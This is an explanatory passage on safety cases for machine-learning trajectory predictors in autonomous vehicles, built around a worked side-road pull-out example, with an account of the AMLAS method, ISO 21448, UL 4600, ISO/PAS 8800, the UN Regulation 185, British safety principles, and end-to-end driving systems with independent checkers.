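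Better reporting would help detect a decline in safety early. Infobae quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously. Hard braking, near misses and forecast errors happen far more often than serious crashes, so a regulator that received data on them for each software release could spot a bad release within weeks.

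## Safety cases and standards

Road data, simulations and proofs support different claims, so a developer has to explain how they combine before anyone can judge whether the vehicle is safe enough. A safety case does this by breaking a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. It also lists the assumptions behind each step, since a false assumption can undermine the argument even if all the evidence is sound.

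*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a University of York method for building this kind of argument for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A developer who finds a problem at one stage may have to return to an earlier one. The paper's worked example is a network that detects stop signs, but the stages also suit a predictor.

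### An argument about the side road

Suppose the ego vehicle might fail to slow for a car emerging from a side road. The next table outlines part of a safety case for this hazard, with illustrative numbers.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | If a waiting car starts to pull out while the ego vehicle is at least 42 m from its path, the ego vehicle slows in time in at least 999 of 1,000 cases |
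| Predictor requirement | Within 0.7 s of the first movement, the predictor gives the car at least a 20% probability of entering the lane, in at least 99 of 100 cases |
| Data requirement | Recorded pull-outs cover the junctions, weather and kinds of driver in the operating area |
| Verification evidence | No misses in 300 pull-outs kept out of training |
| Run-time monitor | If the car leaves all its forecast paths, the planner prepares for the worst case |
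| Remaining doubt | Kinds of pull-out that nobody listed, and faults that disable the predictor and its backup together |

The distances are based on the ego vehicle's braking. At 50 km/h, it needs 31 m to stop: 6.9 m during a response time of 0.5 s and 24.1 m braking at 4 m/s². When it is 42 m from the other car's path, it is three seconds away, so the predictor has about 0.7 s to detect the movement. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² moves only half a metre in that time.

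Paterson and colleagues derive the failure rates from the number of missed stop signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles and the number of signs the vehicle will meet. Suppose a car pulls out in this way once per 1,000 miles, and the developer accepts one failure to slow per million miles. The ego vehicle may then fail to slow for one in 1,000 pull-outs. If a separate emergency-braking system catches nine in ten of the predictor's misses, the predictor may miss one pull-out in 100.

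A predictor could meet this requirement by giving every waiting car a 20% probability of pulling out, so the developer also has to limit false alarms. The stop-sign example allows a false detection in fewer than 1% of camera frames. For the side road, the limit should apply to each waiting car, because a limit per forecast would be too weak. If the predictor makes 50 forecasts while the ego vehicle approaches one waiting car, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%. If there is one waiting car per mile, even one false alarm per 100 waiting cars would produce ten unnecessary slowdowns for every real pull-out.

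An engineer can write the predictor requirement as an STL formula and check it automatically against recordings:

always( car starts to move ∧ ego distance ≥ 42 m ∧ eventually[0, 3 s](car in lane) ⇒ eventually[0, 0.7 s](P(enters lane) ≥ 20%) )

Requiring the car to be in the lane at a later time excludes drivers who creep forward and then stop. The permitted miss rate is not part of the formula, because the rate is measured over many recordings and the formula applies to one. Someone also has to define "starts to move". If perception is accurate to 10 cm, a car accelerating at 2 m/s² has been moving for about 0.3 s before its movement is clear, which is almost half of the 0.7 s.

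#### Data, training and verification

Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For this predictor, relevant data would come from similar junctions and from the vehicle's own perception software, since tracks cleaned up afterwards would make the task too easy. Accuracy includes correctly labelling the moment of first movement. Balance probably requires extra pull-outs in the training set, so the developer then has to check that the predicted probabilities still match how often drivers pull out on the road.

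Completeness is much harder. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. These give 1,728 combinations, none of which describes driver behaviour.

During training, the developer compares candidate networks on an internal test set. Verification uses data that played no part in this comparison, because the best of 20 candidates on one test set may have scored highest partly by luck. By the rule of three, if the network misses none of 300 pull-outs, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At one pull-out per 1,000 miles, this test requires about 300,000 miles of recordings. Repeating it for each of 1,728 combinations would take at least 518 million miles, so the developer has to argue that many combinations are alike or test them in simulation.

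The other kinds of evidence support narrower claims in the same argument. A certificate of perturbation robustness can show that small measurement errors don't hide the movement, and a braking proof can support the claim about the emergency system.

#### Deployment and monitoring

At the deployment stage, the developer has to show that the predictor still meets the requirement inside the vehicle, where forecasts may arrive late. If another car leaves all its forecast paths, the run-time monitor switches the planner to a reachable set that does not assume the car obeys traffic law. This helps only if there is still room to brake.

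The company can also count misses across its fleet, as with conformal regions. If the fleet drives a million miles a week, the company would record about 1,000 pull-outs and, at the permitted rate, ten misses each week. It could usually detect a doubling of the miss rate within a few weeks.

More general warning signs, such as following distance and time to collision, are also useful for finding dangerous moments, but they do not show whether the predictor caused them. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an index of UN vehicle-regulation documents, tested such signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

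### Where the specification runs out

In its scoping argument, AMLAS explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has correctly identified the system safety requirements allocated to the component. Paterson and colleagues also call a complete description of an open environment "particularly challenging". Both problems matter more for a predictor than for a stop-sign detector, because a stop sign has a legal definition and a fixed position, whereas "emerging from a side road" could describe a reversing van or a cyclist leaving a driveway.

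The 42 m in the system requirement is also a choice. Paterson and colleagues suggest checking component requirements by expert review, or by simulating a system whose component meets them. With a perfect predictor that always warns exactly 0.7 s after the car first moves, the ego vehicle stops about a metre short of the car's path if the car starts when the ego vehicle is 42 m away. If the car starts when the ego vehicle is 28 m away, the ego vehicle cannot stop in time, even braking at 8 m/s².

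The table's system requirement doesn't cover that case. A developer could call the collision unavoidable, or could require the ego vehicle to slow down for every waiting car whose driver may not have seen it. Choosing between them requires a judgement about what good driving is and an estimate of how often such drivers pull out, and no test of the network can provide either.

An autonomous vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may operate, such as road types, speeds and weather. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, points out in a comment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that this domain does not define traffic behaviour. A vehicle could therefore stay inside its approved domain while drivers there behave differently from those in the calibration data. BSI's *Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS)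 applications* provides common terms for how automated vehicles and other road users behave. These terms make omissions easier to spot, but they do not show how often each behaviour occurs.

### What three standards require

Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in a system working as designed. For a predictor, an example would be a driver who goes straight on from a turn lane. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard treats a gap in the specification as a possible source of harm, but developers choose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

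UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists topics that the safety case must address, including prediction and machine learning, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no minimum forecast accuracy. This is sensible because displacement error is a poor indicator of safe driving, but two compliant developers may therefore make very different safety claims.

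ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, explain that it assumes the safety analyses and system-level requirements are already complete. It requires developers to trace those requirements to the properties of the AI component, but doesn't prescribe a method. In the side-road example, the developer would have to justify the step from 999 in 1,000 for the vehicle to 99 in 100 for the predictor. That step depends on the backup's rescue rate, so justifying it requires a claim about the whole vehicle.

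None of these standards requires a formal specification. A developer may use an STL formula as evidence, which would make the requirement easier to check, but a reviewed requirement in ordinary language could also be acceptable.

Nolte and colleagues argue that many of the difficulties people attribute to AI come from the open world. The side-road example supports this. If engineers replaced the neural network with hand-written rules, they could inspect every rule and would have less reason to worry about erratic responses to tiny input changes, but they still would not know every way a driver might pull out. Both kinds of system therefore need field monitoring, and Nolte and colleagues say that in severe cases a company should be able to ground its fleet until it has dealt with the problem.

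### The UN regulation in late 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). For countries where authorities approve vehicles before sale, the rules take the form of draft UN Regulation No. 185. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the parties to the agreement six months to object. The regulation will enter into force in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. A party that objects, or gives notice of a later start, will not have to apply it on that date.

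A parallel Global Technical Regulation covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it does not automatically change US law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes its requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft also requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. It sets no numerical performance targets and does not require a particular technology.

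The word "cause" is ambiguous in the side-road example. The driver who pulls out usually has to give way, so an ego vehicle that drives straight into that car may not have caused the collision in a legal sense. The duty to respond to relevant events covers most such cases, provided that someone decides how early the ego vehicle should respond.

Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits prediction, because no fixed set of test scenes could include every driver, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor. A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment provision,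 and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

#### Competent and careful drivers

The UN regulation requires, as a general concept, that the vehicle be at least as safe as one driven by a competent and careful human. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this concept. They may compare the vehicle with a reference driver or assess its behaviour, and the guidance does not favour either approach.

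The choice of reference driver can decide whether a vehicle passes. A modelled driver who approaches the side road at 50 km/h, responds one second after the other car moves and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 30 m to stop. The ego vehicle in the example does slightly better, stopping within 29 m if it brakes at 8 m/s². But a more defensive driver might slow to 40 km/h on seeing a car waiting, and would need only 21 m. By that standard, the ego vehicle falls short whenever the car pulls out between 21 and 29 m ahead.

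Great Britain uses the same idea, with the words reversed, in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government must frame its safety principles with the aim that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. It published a draft of these principles on 17 June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which closed on 9 September according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft sets the standard at the safety level of such drivers, which the government considers higher than the average driver's.

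The government's earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, so the draft lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour. For example, vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, and should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". The draft omits a numerical safety target because early deployments in Britain would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met it. It also leaves explainability to other parts of the regulatory framework. The principles require vehicles to anticipate hazards, but not to have a separate predictor or produce a readable forecast.

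Under the tenth principle, any human driving data that developers use to judge whether a vehicle drives safely should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules. That makes sense as a standard for the ego vehicle, but training or testing a predictor only on such drivers would leave out the distracted driver who pulls out without looking.

### Vehicles without a separate predictor

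An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into a driving path. It may anticipate that a car will pull out, but it need not output a forecast that an engineer can compare with what that car did. Without one, the predictor requirement in the side-road example cannot be applied, and the developer has to test the system requirement directly.

Regulators have not settled how to treat end-to-end driving systems. In an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan credits these systems with flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. It also raises concerns about limited visibility into their decisions, about reproducibility, and about finding the cause of an accident. Japan proposes that the UN working group first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements specific to these systems, and only then consider amendments.

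#### The case for a forecast or a checker

By logging forecasts, a company can find dangerous prediction errors that caused no crash. The logs also help explain the errors that did cause one. Zoox could attribute its Las Vegas crash to an overconfident prediction because its software had made an explicit prediction.

An independent rule-based checker can test the proposed path against a safe-distance rule such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, without needing the network's forecast, and brake if the path fails. Engineers can prove properties of this small program, and the proofs still hold after they retrain the large network. The checker is therefore probably the most useful place for a formal specification in an end-to-end vehicle.

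The checker's benefit depends on how independent its failures are of the network's. Suppose the network fails to slow for one in 1,000 cars that pull out, and the checker catches 99% of these failures. The combined failure rate is then one in 100,000. But if a tenth of the network's failures happen because neither system detects the car, and the checker catches 99% of the rest, the combined rate is about one in 9,000. Using the checker also reintroduces the assumptions about other road users that formal safety proofs need.

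#### The case for judging the whole vehicle

The strongest argument for judging behaviour is that the hazard comes from what the ego vehicle does, and in the closed-loop studies more accurate forecasts on recorded data did not reliably lead to better driving. A rule that every vehicle must have a separate predictor would also require one software design even if another proved safer. The UN rules avoid this because they do not mandate any particular technology.

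Passing only bounding boxes and speeds from perception to the predictor can also discard useful information. For example, a driver who is looking the other way may be about to pull out, and an end-to-end network could learn to use that cue directly from the camera image.

Behavioural tests need a lot of data. Showing that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 pull-outs takes about 3,000 pull-outs without a failure, ten times as many as the predictor test, and the developer would have to repeat the test after a major update. Formal verification has done little to reduce this testing so far, because the published proofs about steering networks cover only specific roads and disturbances. Testing the whole vehicle is the right final test, but it is a poor way to find out why the vehicle fails.

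A compromise is to train one network end to end and have it also output a forecast. The forecast is useful evidence only if the network's planned path depends on it. A network could correctly forecast that a vehicle will pull out while another part of it plans to drive on. Developers can test for this dependence by changing the internal signals that produce the forecast and checking whether the planned path changes too.

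#### What developers claim

Companies combine these approaches. Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* describes a model trained end to end that still forecasts other road users and produces signals for validating the planned path. Nvidia said in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end system alongside a conventional safety system. Mobileye's 2024 paper *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems* proposes a "guardian" that checks whether the primary system's output is valid, and a fallback for when it is not.

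Wayve relies more on a single learned driver. In December 2025 it presented GAIA-3, a generative model that can re-create a recorded drive with a different path for the ego vehicle while keeping the rest of the scene consistent. This allows many repeatable tests of an end-to-end system on realistic images. If the other cars keep to their recorded motion, though, they don't react to the ego vehicle's new path, which is a weakness of any replay test.

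These documents are the companies' own accounts of their designs. The independent IIHS study of Waymo's crash rates supports the safety case for the service as a whole, but it doesn't show how often the path validation prevented a crash. The insurance research that the British consultation cites used data that Waymo provided, and the consultation warns that the findings may not apply to other operators.

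An assessor could test a checker by running the same simulated pull-outs with it on and off, then counting both prevented collisions and unnecessary braking. The assessor would need access to the software, which may be hard to get when a carmaker buys the driving system from a supplier. A British paper of October 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, considers approving automated driving systems separately from the vehicles that use them. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every car model, but the paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.
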